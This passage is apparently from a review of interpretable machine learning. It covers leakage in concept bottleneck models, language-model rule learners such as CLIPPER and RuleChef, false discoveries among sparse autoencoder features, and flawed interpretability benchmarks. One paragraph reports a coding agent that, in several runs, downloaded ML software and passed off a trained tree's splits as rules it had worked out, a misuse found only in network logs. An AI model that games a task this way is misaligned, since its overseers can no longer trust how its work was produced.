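BC-LLM mainly uses yes-or-no answers to avoid what researchers call leakage, where a concept's score carries information its name doesn't mention. For example, a person asked whether a bird has a grey breast will answer no if the breast is blue, but a program that gives a score between 0 and 1 might return 0.2 for a blue breast or a grey head. That 0.2 helps to identify the species, but the name "grey breast" doesn't explain why.

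Suppose the lender has a concept bottleneck model that reads application letters and scores each one for the concept "has missed a payment". The model predicts default for any score above 0.2.

| Applicants | Missed a payment? | Model's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 8 | yes | 0.9 | defaulted |
| 7 | no | 0.3 | defaulted |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | no | 0.1 | repaid |

If a clerk reads any score below 0.5 as "no", the missed-payments concept is correct for all eight applicants, and so is every prediction. But applicant 7's score also carries other information, perhaps about debt, which leads the model to predict that the applicant won't repay. A clerk who checks the score finds nothing wrong with it. If the clerk then changes it to 0, its true value, the model wrongly predicts that applicant 7 will repay.

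Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures of leakage. Both use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the information gain about b from knowing a, as in a decision tree. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, y the outcome and H entropy. Concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

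Leakage is how much more information the score gives about the outcome than the true value does. In the loan table, knowing who has missed a payment gives 0.549 bits about default. The model's scores separate all the defaulters from everyone else, which gives the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.451 bits.

Interconcept leakage is how much more two scores reveal about each other than the two true values do:

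ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The only applicant with a score of 0.3 for missed payments has high debt, so that score also contains information about debt. If the model's debt scores equal the true values, the interconcept leakage is 0.16.

### What leakage does to corrections

An intervention replaces a concept's score with its true value, in the hope of improving the prediction. Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept in many models, then measured how far each model's accuracy fell below what a predictor trained on the true concepts could achieve. In all eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage tended to have a larger gap, with correlations from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for images of simple shapes. Interconcept leakage was usually less strongly correlated with the gap.

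Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal the problem at all. Two of the researchers' models for the simple shapes had an accuracy of 1.000 on both the concepts and the final task. When the models were given the true concepts, one model's accuracy stayed at 1.000 and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

Neither a low leakage score nor a good response to corrections proves that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero on both leakage measures because it bypassed its concepts altogether and predicted from the image. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, which are often trained with corrected concepts, can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily.

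### Stopping leakage or living with it

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several choices that a designer can change:

- The list of concepts is incomplete, so the model hides the missing information in the concepts it has. The remedy is to test whether the true concepts are enough to predict the outcome, and to add concepts if they aren't. If none are available, the researchers advise against using a concept-based model.
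- The scores can hold more than the concept needs. A yes/no concept should get a yes/no score or, failing that, a probability.
- Training puts too little weight on getting the concepts right. Designers often train both parts of the model together to minimise λ × (concept error) + (outcome error), and a small λ encourages leakage. Raising it helps up to a point.
- The final predictor is too simple. If it can only add up scores but the outcome depends on combinations of concepts, the model may encode the combinations in the scores.

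The surest remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass only yes/no values between them, so that no extra information gets through. This lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes models trained to recognise 200 species of birds from 22 of the 112 available named concepts. A model with almost no leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model that could also use 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts about as well.

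That model also responded well to corrections, because its training included a penalty for errors made when all the named concepts had their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, which it usually is. According to the paper, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete.

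The case for accuracy is strong, but that last point is wrong about a model with strict yes/no concepts. Such a model will make more mistakes, but a person who knows the concepts and the final formula can work out exactly what it will predict, which nobody can do when the prediction also depends on 500 unnamed numbers.

The training penalty can also fail when people correct only some of the concepts, as they usually do. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty, the models did slightly better once every concept was right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before any correction. The final predictor had learned to work with certain combinations of scores, and a partial correction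 can produce a combination that was absent from training. The team added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which lowered the share of orders with this problem to 51.4% and made the remaining harm much smaller, with almost no change in accuracy.

Leakage is a particular risk when a language model proposes the concepts and nobody labels the data. Many such systems score a concept by the similarity between the embeddings of its description and the image, and this graded score can reflect much else about the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one of these systems, the label-free concept bottleneck model, by replacing its scores with the true values of the concepts. The model's accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of three other kinds of concept bottleneck model rose.

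## How the methods compare in accuracy and size on the same data

Most of the methods so far were tested on different data. CORELS predicted new criminal charges, BC-LLM identified birds and HypotheSAEs compared headlines, so nobody can rank them by their published scores. A fair comparison requires training each method on the same cases and testing it on the same held-out ones. Several recent studies do this for readable predictors, but few of them include a method that discovers concepts.

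### Putting a language model inside a rule learner

The most detailed comparison comes from Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. They started from SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen, who also created RIPPER, published with Yoram Singer in 1999. SLIPPER uses boosting, which means that it gives every training case a weight and shifts the weight towards cases that the rules so far handle badly. Their own program, CLIPPER, keeps this procedure but has a language model write the rules. If the task is to predict who will default on a loan, it works like this:

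1. Draw up to 100 training cases, favouring those with high weights.
2. Show them to the language model, which writes a short piece of Python code that tests for one combination of attributes.
3. Run the rule on all the training cases. Let p be the total weight of the defaulters it covers and q the total weight of the repayers it covers.
4. Keep the rule if √p − √q is high enough. Otherwise, discard it and adjust the default score, which applies to everyone.
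5. Change the weights of the cases and start again.

SLIPPER replaces the first two steps with a greedy search, normally over all the training cases. Both programs give each rule a weight of

α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is 1 divided by twice the number of training cases. A rule that covers defaulters with a total weight of 0.30 and repayers with a total weight of 0.10 gets about 0.55. The program then divides the weights of those defaulters by e^0.55, which is 1.73, and multiplies the weights of those repayers by the same number. Both totals become about 0.17, so the same rule would now be useless and the next one has to find something new. The constant ε matters when a rule covers no repayers, as with "has missed a payment" in the loan table. That rule would otherwise have an infinite weight, but with eight applicants it gets 0.97.

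To classify a new applicant, the program starts with the default score, adds the weight of each rule that applies to the applicant, and predicts default if the total is above zero. A person reads the model much like a point score, although the points aren't whole numbers. The language model isn't used at this stage.

In one run on census data, CLIPPER's first rule predicted an income above $50,000 for married people aged 30 or over who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week. The language model could use a tool to compute p and q for any condition. Without the age limit, the rule had a p of 0.141 and a q of 0.021. Adding the limit lowered q to 0.016 and left p unchanged.

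### Results on tables

Before building CLIPPER, Kumar and colleagues compared 12 learners that produce readable models. They used eight datasets to predict, for example, who will have a stroke, who will reoffend and whether water is safe to drink. They held out a quarter of each dataset and trained on up to five sample sizes, with ten random samples of each size. Across 4,510 runs, SLIPPER looked like the strongest of the rule learners, followed by CORELS.

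They then tested CLIPPER with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model from Google. When CLIPPER and SLIPPER could each use only 100 cases to write each rule, CLIPPER made fewer errors at all nine training sizes, from 100 to 2,000 cases. But SLIPPER doesn't need that restriction, and when it searched all the training cases, it overtook CLIPPER at about 500 cases. Showing the language model more cases didn't help, possibly because it estimates statistics less accurately from longer samples.

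Hints did help. They listed the best single condition that SLIPPER's search had found for each attribute, and how well each condition did on the full training data. With hints, CLIPPER beat full-data SLIPPER at every size except 2,000, where its error was 21.6% and SLIPPER's was 21.3%. These averages leave out a small dataset about college attendance. Including it puts SLIPPER slightly ahead at 600 cases too.

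The table gives the average share of held-out cases that each method got wrong on the other seven datasets.

| Method | 250 training cases | 1,200 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with hints | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER, 100 cases per rule | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, all cases | 23.9% | 22.0% |
| SLIPPER, 100 cases per rule | 24.0% | 23.4% |
| CORELS | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| Greedy rule list | 25.4% | 24.2% |
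| RuleFit | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| Boosted stumps | 23.3% | 21.7% |

The last two methods, boosted stumps and RuleFit, did about as well as CLIPPER with hints. Kumar and colleagues class them as ensembles and leave them out of their main comparison of CLIPPER with other rule learners. But the boosted stumps only add up the answers to 15 questions, each about one attribute, and RuleFit combines at most 30 rules with a linear formula. Neither is obviously harder to read than a set of weighted rules. A lender with an ordinary table would therefore gain little accuracy by using a language model.

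The differences are small throughout, partly because there is little to learn from some datasets. In the stroke data, predicting that nobody will have a stroke is wrong only 4.9% of the time, and no method trained on 1,200 cases did better.

CLIPPER's extra accuracy also came with longer models. At 1,200 cases, the version with hints kept an average of 15.2 rules, compared with 7.9 for full-data SLIPPER, and its error was 0.3 points lower. When the language model could also request new hints while writing a rule, the models trained on 2,000 cases had from 1 to 74 rules.

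Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which could inspect all 250 training cases and run their own programs. Four agents with stronger models had average errors of 23.0% to 24.0%, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER on the same samples, but they cost $0.39 to $1.02 per run, while CLIPPER cost about $0.04. The procedure around the model seems to matter more than the choice of model. Errors were within 1.5 points of each other when CLIPPER used six different language models, but asking Gemini for a complete classifier at once, instead of one rule at a time, raised the error at 1,200 cases from 22.4% to 24.8%.

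### What the names contribute

A search like SLIPPER's treats "has missed a payment" as a column of ones and zeros. A language model can also use the meaning of the words, which may help it pick out relevant columns from little data. To test this, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, attributes, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes such as "a01". With 250 training cases, CLIPPER's average error on all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

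Full-data SLIPPER had an error of 23.1% at that size. CLIPPER's error was lower than that with the real names but higher without them, so its advantage on small tables seems to come from background knowledge rather than a better search method. Hiding the names raised the error by 3.3 points for drinking water and 2.7 points for customers leaving a telephone company, but lowered it by 2.2 points for college attendance, where the background knowledge may have been misleading.

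The test can't separate the effect of Gemini's general knowledge from that of its memory of these datasets. They have been public for years, and Gemini's training data may include analyses of them. On a lender's private records, Gemini would have only general knowledge to draw on, so the benefit could be smaller.

### Results on text

The margins are much larger on text. Kumar and colleagues used five datasets of spam and customer or film reviews. With 750 training texts, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other learners, a type of decision tree. CLIPPER had an advantage because it received the raw text and could produce regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters, while SLIPPER received only a list of the words in each text. With the same word lists, CLIPPER's error rose only to 16.4%.

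The comparison also included a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after Gemini's training data ended, to check that Gemini hadn't just memorized public datasets. With 750 abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% on the raw text and 9.0% on word lists, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. With only 50 abstracts, CLIPPER did much better even on word lists, with an error of 13.6% against SLIPPER's 17.7%. This fits the result for tables, where knowing what the words mean helped most when there were few examples.

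*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a program of the same name that also uses a language model to write rules. The model writes a set of rules from a description of the task and some labelled examples. The program then sorts the rules' mistakes by type and prompts the model to correct the rules, using a sample of each type. It keeps a correction if F1 doesn't fall or precision rises on examples set aside for this purpose. When two rules of equal priority conflict, the program uses the one with the higher precision, after lowering the scores of rules that have rarely applied. A rule that was right both times it applied therefore ranks below one that was right 95 times out of 100. The lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.34 and 0.89, respectively.

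Kovács and colleagues tried RuleChef on 200 questions from bank customers, each about one of five subjects, such as exchange rates or the arrival of a new card. It wrote 126 rules, which answered 62.5% of the questions, and 97.6% of those answers were right. A language model asked directly answered 98% of all the questions correctly. The researchers call their results preliminary, and the figures come from single runs.

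Kumar and colleagues ran CLIPPER and RuleChef on the same task, with the same language model and training questions. CLIPPER made fewer errors in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 39.7% for RuleChef.

This exaggerates the difference in the quality of the rules. RuleChef's rules answered only about half of the questions, and the researchers assigned the rest to whichever subject was most common in training. The test had five equally common subjects, so that guess is wrong four times out of five, which alone would produce an overall error of about 40%. Kovács and colleagues designed RuleChef to favour precision, and suggest passing the unanswered questions to a language model. A bank willing to do that would care more about how often the answered questions are right, but CLIPPER is clearly better for a bank that needs the rules to handle every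 question.

### Readable and opaque models

These comparisons are all between readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a user gives up by insisting on one. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) address this in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, the larger benchmark from which the eight tabular datasets come. They compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets, carefully tuning each model, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

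That supports Rudin's view that simple models often do as well as complicated ones, at least for additive models. It doesn't show whether the same is true of short rule lists, which are more restricted. Kruschel and colleagues also assessed interpretability through their own examination of the models' graphs, which doesn't test whether other people can use them.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of readable model and many more datasets. For predicting numbers, they compared nine methods on 137 datasets and found a fairly consistent ranking, led by explainable boosting machines, a form of generalised additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes/no outcomes, they compared seven methods, including greedy trees, optimal trees and logistic regression, on 79 datasets and found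 no stable ranking. Measures such as a dataset's size or the balance between its outcomes didn't reliably predict which method would perform best.

The tabular tasks used to test CLIPPER all have yes/no outcomes, so a lead of half a point on seven or eight of them is weak evidence that a method will also lead on a new task. A lender would do better to try several methods on its own records.

### Discovered concepts against trees

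*XNNTab* (2025) directly compares discovered concepts with decision trees on tables. It trains a neural network on the table and uses a sparse autoencoder to turn the network's internal numbers into features people can interpret. The comparison covers seven datasets and uses macro F1, which is F1 averaged over the possible outcomes.

XNNTab scored higher than a decision tree on all seven datasets. The smallest gap was 0.795 against 0.787, and the largest was 0.634 against 0.448. It stayed within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network on every dataset, so making the features sparse barely lowered its score. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees and is not readable, scored higher than XNNTab on six of the seven.

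These scores measure the features, but the descriptions a person would read may fit those features badly. A decision tree doesn't have this problem because it predicts using the same questions a person reads. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to score the cases using only the descriptions, as Movva and colleagues did with headlines, and then predict from those scores.

No published study seems to have compared HypotheSAEs, LLooM or BC-LLM with CLIPPER or RuleChef on the same text documents. Their separate results can't be compared directly, because HypotheSAEs and LLooM are mostly designed to find informative concepts, while CLIPPER and RuleChef are designed to label every text correctly. A researcher choosing between a list of described concepts and a set of rules therefore has no figures comparing their accuracy or size.

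### Running a rule and judging a description

The methods also differ in what it takes to apply their results, which accuracy figures don't show. A computer can run a rule written as code on a million cases for almost no money and get the same answers every time. With LLooM's concepts, a person or a language model has to judge every text, which costs more and adds mistakes. When a prediction is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the concept or the judgment caused the error.

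Code has the greatest advantage when a text's form determines whether it belongs to a category. Kovács and colleagues had RuleChef find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. In one run, F1 was 0.81 for items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 0.36 for items that depend on meaning, such as people, organisations and places. Asking a language model to find the items directly worked better for items that depend on meaning and worse for those with a regular format. Investigators can use both methods. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, used simple text patterns to sort AI agents' messages into basic types, such as questions, and an AI classifier to sort them by project.

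A rule written as code can match things its name doesn't cover, even when the code runs exactly as written. One of RuleChef's rules was called "QUANTITY" but also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. It had applied only twice in the examples set aside for checking and was right both times, yet F1 for quantities in the test documents was 0.06. Kovács and colleagues found the fault by reading the rules. They gave the program a one-sentence instruction never to match such numbers, and F1 rose to 0.36. One of CLIPPER's rules for medical notes gives the patient's sex as female if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl", so it would mislabel a man whose note says his daughter is "a healthy girl".

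Faults like these are easy to understand and fix once someone has noticed them, but the benchmarks don't measure how often people would notice them. Kumar and colleagues report that the typical CLIPPER model for tables has between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, and they consider this well within what people can inspect. But no one in the study had to check the rules or find a mistake in them. The number of rules can also understate how much people would have to read. For the medical notes, CLIPPER typically wrote about six rules to extract one kind of value, such as a patient's weight, and together these rules ran to about 80 lines of code.

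Readers also can't tell from finished rules how they were produced. Kumar and colleagues wanted the coding agents to work out rules by examining the data, but their instructions restricted only the final program. In 10 of its 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's model Sol downloaded standard machine-learning software. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's questions into ordinary if-then statements. When the researchers explicitly banned this, the agent's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. They found the downloads in records of the agent's network access, because the rules looked just like the ones they had asked for.

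## Automatic tests of a concept and its description

Austin and colleagues tested a couple of hundred diagnoses and found some that seemed to depend on people's star signs. A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher many more chances to be misled. If a researcher tests 10,000 features that have nothing to do with the outcome, each at the usual 5% level, about 500 will seem related to it by chance.

Carlson works out a less extreme case, in which an experiment affects 100 of the 10,000 features. Even if the tests detect all 100, they also pass 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of the 595 features that pass, 83% are false positives.

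### Limiting the number of false finds

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 10,000 features needs a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%, but it misses many real effects in experiments with only a few hundred people. Carlson's method lets the researcher tolerate a few mistakes. The researcher chooses a number k, and the method ensures that, in large samples,

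P(k or more false finds) ≤ 0.05

With k = 5, someone who gets 17 finds can be fairly confident that at least 13 are real. The method sets its threshold by simulating what chance alone would produce:

1. For each feature, calculate how much each person's answer pushes the difference between the treated and untreated groups above or below its average.
2. Multiply each person's values by a random number, using the same number for all of that person's features. This removes the real effects but keeps the correlations between features.
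3. Add up the results for each feature and note the kth largest total. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold at the value that the kth largest total exceeds in only 5% of the repeats.
4. Keep the features whose real difference is above the threshold. If there are at least k of them, recalculate the threshold for the rest, which may let in a few more.

Keeping the correlations matters because features overlap. Five features that respond to the same phrase tend to pass or fail together, whereas the Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible pattern of overlap.

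The proof requires k to be small but gives no limit for a given dataset. To choose k, Carlson suggests assigning people to imaginary treatments at random, so that every find is false, and raising k until too many finds appear. The method can also limit the share of finds that are false. With k = 5 and 162 finds, a researcher could accept the next 13 features as well and still have 95% confidence that at most 10% of the 175 are false.

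Carlson tests the patterns on the main sample and reserves 10% to 20% of the texts for scoring descriptions, so the test protects against chance with a threshold rather than held-out data. Training the autoencoder on other texts also helps, because nobody could have fitted its features to the experiment.

### What the method found in economics experiments

In the November 2026 draft, Carlson reanalyses four experiments from three published studies.

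| Experiment | People | Features | Finds, k = 1 | Finds, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Judging someone who opposes defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing a work email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, some participants read that inflation came from spending that households had put off during the pandemic. The next day, all participants explained inflation in their own words. The original researchers had sorted these answers by hand into 16 themes. They found that people who had read the account mentioned this pent-up demand 37.8 percentage points more often than those who had not, and the energy crisis 7.9 points less often.

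Carlson's search found a feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" that rose by nearly as much. No feature specific to energy fell, but several about the war in Ukraine and other countries did, so people may have turned away from foreign causes in general. The search also found increased mentions of greed and Joe Biden's presidency, which the original coding had missed.

In the police experiment, participants saw a tweet by someone who opposed defunding the police and explained why they thought that person held the view. Some versions of the tweet said that the person had first read an article on the subject. Participants who saw those versions mentioned academic credentials nearly 10 percentage points more often and being persuaded by arguments about 7 percentage points more often. The original researchers had investigated both explanations in separate experiments.

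The emails written with ChatGPT had fewer exclamation marks and more reassuring language. They also more often contained the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". That phrase accounts for three of the 128 finds, so there are fewer than 128 separate discoveries.

The method recovered known results from raw text without anyone choosing themes, which is good evidence that it works. The new results are less certain, because Carlson had not registered the analysis in advance and nobody has yet looked for the same effects in new participants. In Carlson's simulations, the limit on false findings held in all but the smallest samples, so the email study, with 138 people, deserves the most caution.

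### Whether the same features come back

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and a second run on the same data can learn substantially different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues wanted a method whose results don't depend on the starting point. In *BEYOND SAES* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), they trace part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the feature values in a single step. Errors in these estimates then distort the features themselves. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each embedding x, it searches for the feature values a that minimise

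½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

Here W holds the features' directions, b is a constant and λ sets the penalty for using features. This penalty makes the features' values too small, so ConSDL re-estimates the values of the chosen features without it. Training also penalises near-duplicate features that are active for the same input.

Choi and colleagues first used artificial data built from known features. When the data had about 3,000 true features, all equally common, the directions a standard sparse autoencoder learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With about 12,000 features, the similarity fell to 0.37. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's features were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six existing methods, and the features' values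 were 35.9% more consistent.

Across the artificial datasets, methods that found similar features in each run also tended to find features closer to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Rerunning the search is therefore a useful check when nobody knows the true features. But these datasets were built from a few active features at a time, which may not be true of the numbers inside a language model.

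Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about existing autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the autoencoder with roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data. To explain these results, they propose that embeddings are built from a fixed stock of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. Some broad features disappear as the autoencoder grows, apparently splitting into narrower ones, but return at even larger sizes.

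The two papers are compatible if common features are stable and rare ones are not. That would be a problem for discovery, because the clearest advantage of sparse autoencoders over language models so far has been in finding rare topics. A researcher who finds a rare concept therefore has particular reason to retrain the autoencoder and check whether the concept reappears.

### Random baselines

A feature can be stable and easy to describe without showing anything about what the model has learned. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites two studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, or given random feature directions, get interpretability scores close to those of properly trained ones. In the 2021 BERT study, annotators had already seen patterns even in arbitrary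 mixtures of the model's numbers.

Anyone who claims that a language model represents a concept needs to show that a random model doesn't do equally well. This comparison matters less when the goal is only to sort survey answers, because a feature from a random model can still be useful for that, as long as it picks out a recognisable group and the pattern holds in new data.

### Detection scores and rare concepts

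The detection score measures how well a description fits a feature. It is often the share of texts on which a judge, usually a language model working only from the description, correctly predicts whether the feature is active. This share can be misleading when the concept is rare.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 1% of them belong to a concept, and the judge is right about 90% of members and 90% of non-members. The table compares this pool of applicants with a test in which half the cases are members.

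| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members the judge picks | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-members the judge picks | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of picks that are members | 90% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A judge who never picked anyone would be 99% accurate on the second group. The errors can also hide a real pattern. If half the members default and 10% of everyone else does, about 13% of the people the judge picks will default. The lender would see little reason to care about the concept, even though its members default at five times the rate of everyone else.

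Carlson counts a description as good if its accuracy on held-out texts is above 0.75. For a feature that occurs in 10% of texts, a description that matches no texts would score 0.90. Carlson also gives formulas for precision and recall, which would reveal this problem, but reports accuracy for the experiments. The email study also left only about 35 emails for scoring descriptions, so an accuracy of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

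In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report F1 because accuracy can mislead when features are rare. But they calculate it from 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't, as in the first column of the table. A good F1 on such a test doesn't show how well the description would perform on a whole collection.

Their study also shows that the ranking of methods can depend on how one averages the scores. Many features are interpretable only when strongly active. For example, one feature in a small language model responded to comments in Python code at its higher values and to all sorts of text at its lower ones. Quirke and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting features to being either on or off.

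On a plain average, descriptions of the on/off features fitted at least as well as those of ordinary features. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, descriptions of the ordinary features fitted slightly better. The on/off method produced some features that had no recognisable meaning and were active very often, in one case on more than half of all words and word fragments. The plain average suits someone browsing a list of features, who sees each one once, while the weighted average suits someone trying to understand particular texts, where the common features appear repeatedly.

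### High scores without the description

A detection test should at least require the judge to use the description. Chen checked several public collections of tests and found that simple rules could get high scores without using the description.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features. In its version of a test called fuzzing, a language model sees a short text with some words or word fragments marked and decides whether the marked ones match the description. In texts that activate the feature, the program that builds the test marks only the places where the feature reaches at least 30% of its highest value. In the other texts, it marks as many random places as the average number where the feature is active at all in the activating texts. More places are usually active than reach 30%, so the texts that don't activate the feature had an average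 of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that do.

A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members, for 500 features of the language model GPT-2. The counting rule scored 0.969 when given the number of marks in the non-members, while the language models that read the descriptions had scored 0.838. A version given only the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its published code.

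Other collections contain different clues. In 91% of Neuronpedia's activating texts, the feature is strongest at the exact middle, because the program cuts each text around that point. In OpenAI's tests, a language model predicts how strongly a neuron responds to each word. The five texts with the strongest responses come first in OpenAI's files. Predicting a high value for every word in those five texts gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true responses, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions give 0.160.

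These rules show that a high score is possible without the description, but they don't show that the language models got their scores that way. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, hardly changed. In another test, Chen replaced the original texts with new ones cut at random points, and the features kept a similar order (rank correlation 0.73). Published comparisons between methods may therefore be right even where the scores mean little.

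A better test replaces a feature's description with that of another feature. On the new texts, a commercial model called Jev predicted the features' responses with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given the wrong ones. This large drop is good evidence that Jev was using the content of the descriptions. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the description.

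### Human labels and edited images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid written descriptions altogether. They compare features with labels that people have already given to images, such as "striped belly" for a bird. An autoencoder may divide one such label between several features, perhaps one for striped sparrows and another for striped woodpeckers. The program therefore builds a group of features step by step:

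1. Find the feature that best matches the images with the label.
2. Set aside the labelled images that this feature covers.
3. Find the feature that best matches the remaining ones, and add it to the group.
4. Stop when another feature would no longer improve the F1 of the whole group, which counts as active if any of its features is.

A larger autoencoder will match more labels by luck because it has more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

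A feature can match a label well without representing the same concept. If most striped birds in the photographs sit on branches, a feature for branches will match the label "striped" fairly well. To detect such cases, the researchers also made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped while the rest of the picture stays the same. The features matched to "striped" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off, while a feature for branches would not change.

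Only these two of the measures they examined reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the edits, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. The test gives stronger evidence than a language model's opinion of a description, but it works only for concepts that someone has already labelled. Discovery methods are meant to find new concepts, and the test would give these no credit because they would match no label.

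### Medical concepts in other hospitals

*Glyph* combines a strict test for patterns with a check in other hospitals. It used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from the abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results of 14,652 patients. It then tested each feature against 141 diagnoses made one to four years later, which makes 604,185 pairs. At the 5% level, about 30,000 pairs would pass by chance, so *Glyph* used the Bonferroni correction to lower the threshold to 0.00000008. At that threshold, 4,463 associations between 397 concepts and later disease passed.

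The researchers then looked for the same associations in three other groups of patients, without retraining anything. They used a less strict threshold, designed to keep false associations to about 5% of those that passed.

| Patients | Associations that reappeared |
|---|---|
| 3,667 others from the same site | 69.3% |
| 17,224 at a second site | 74.3% |
| A third site, in another state | 54.7% (without laboratory results) |

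The second site probably did better than the first because it had more patients, which makes a real association easier to detect. Effects can also be smaller at outside sites. For one concept from the reports, cirrhosis and swollen veins, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of later liver cancer by 2.45 in the original group and 2.55 in the other patients from that site, but by only 1.73 and 1.64 at the two outside sites.

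Doctors already know that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this concept is a check on the method rather than a discovery. To see whether Glyph added anything, the researchers had an AI agent search 342,647 medical papers and recreate 411 published risk markers from the hospital's data. For each diagnosis, they took the ten best Glyph concepts and the ten best published markers. The Glyph associations reappeared in the other patients 64.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the published markers. Some published markers may have done worse because the agent recreated them poorly.

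An association that reappears everywhere may still simply reflect existing illness. For example, some features detected tubes and drains, which are common in people who are already ill. Many associations weakened when the researchers adjusted for signs of general illness, but one concept from the scans and three from the laboratory results still predicted a wide range of diseases.

Nearly half of the scan concepts linked to later disease were not consistently mentioned in the radiologists' reports. These concepts are the most interesting candidates for discovery, but also the hardest to describe automatically, because Glyph relies on the reports to describe the scans. A radiologist would have to look at the scans to identify them.

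### Language models as substitute readers

A description can fit its concept and still not help anyone predict what a model will do. Forward simulation tests directly whether it helps, but comparing many methods this way takes many participants. Some researchers therefore use a language model in place of the participants.

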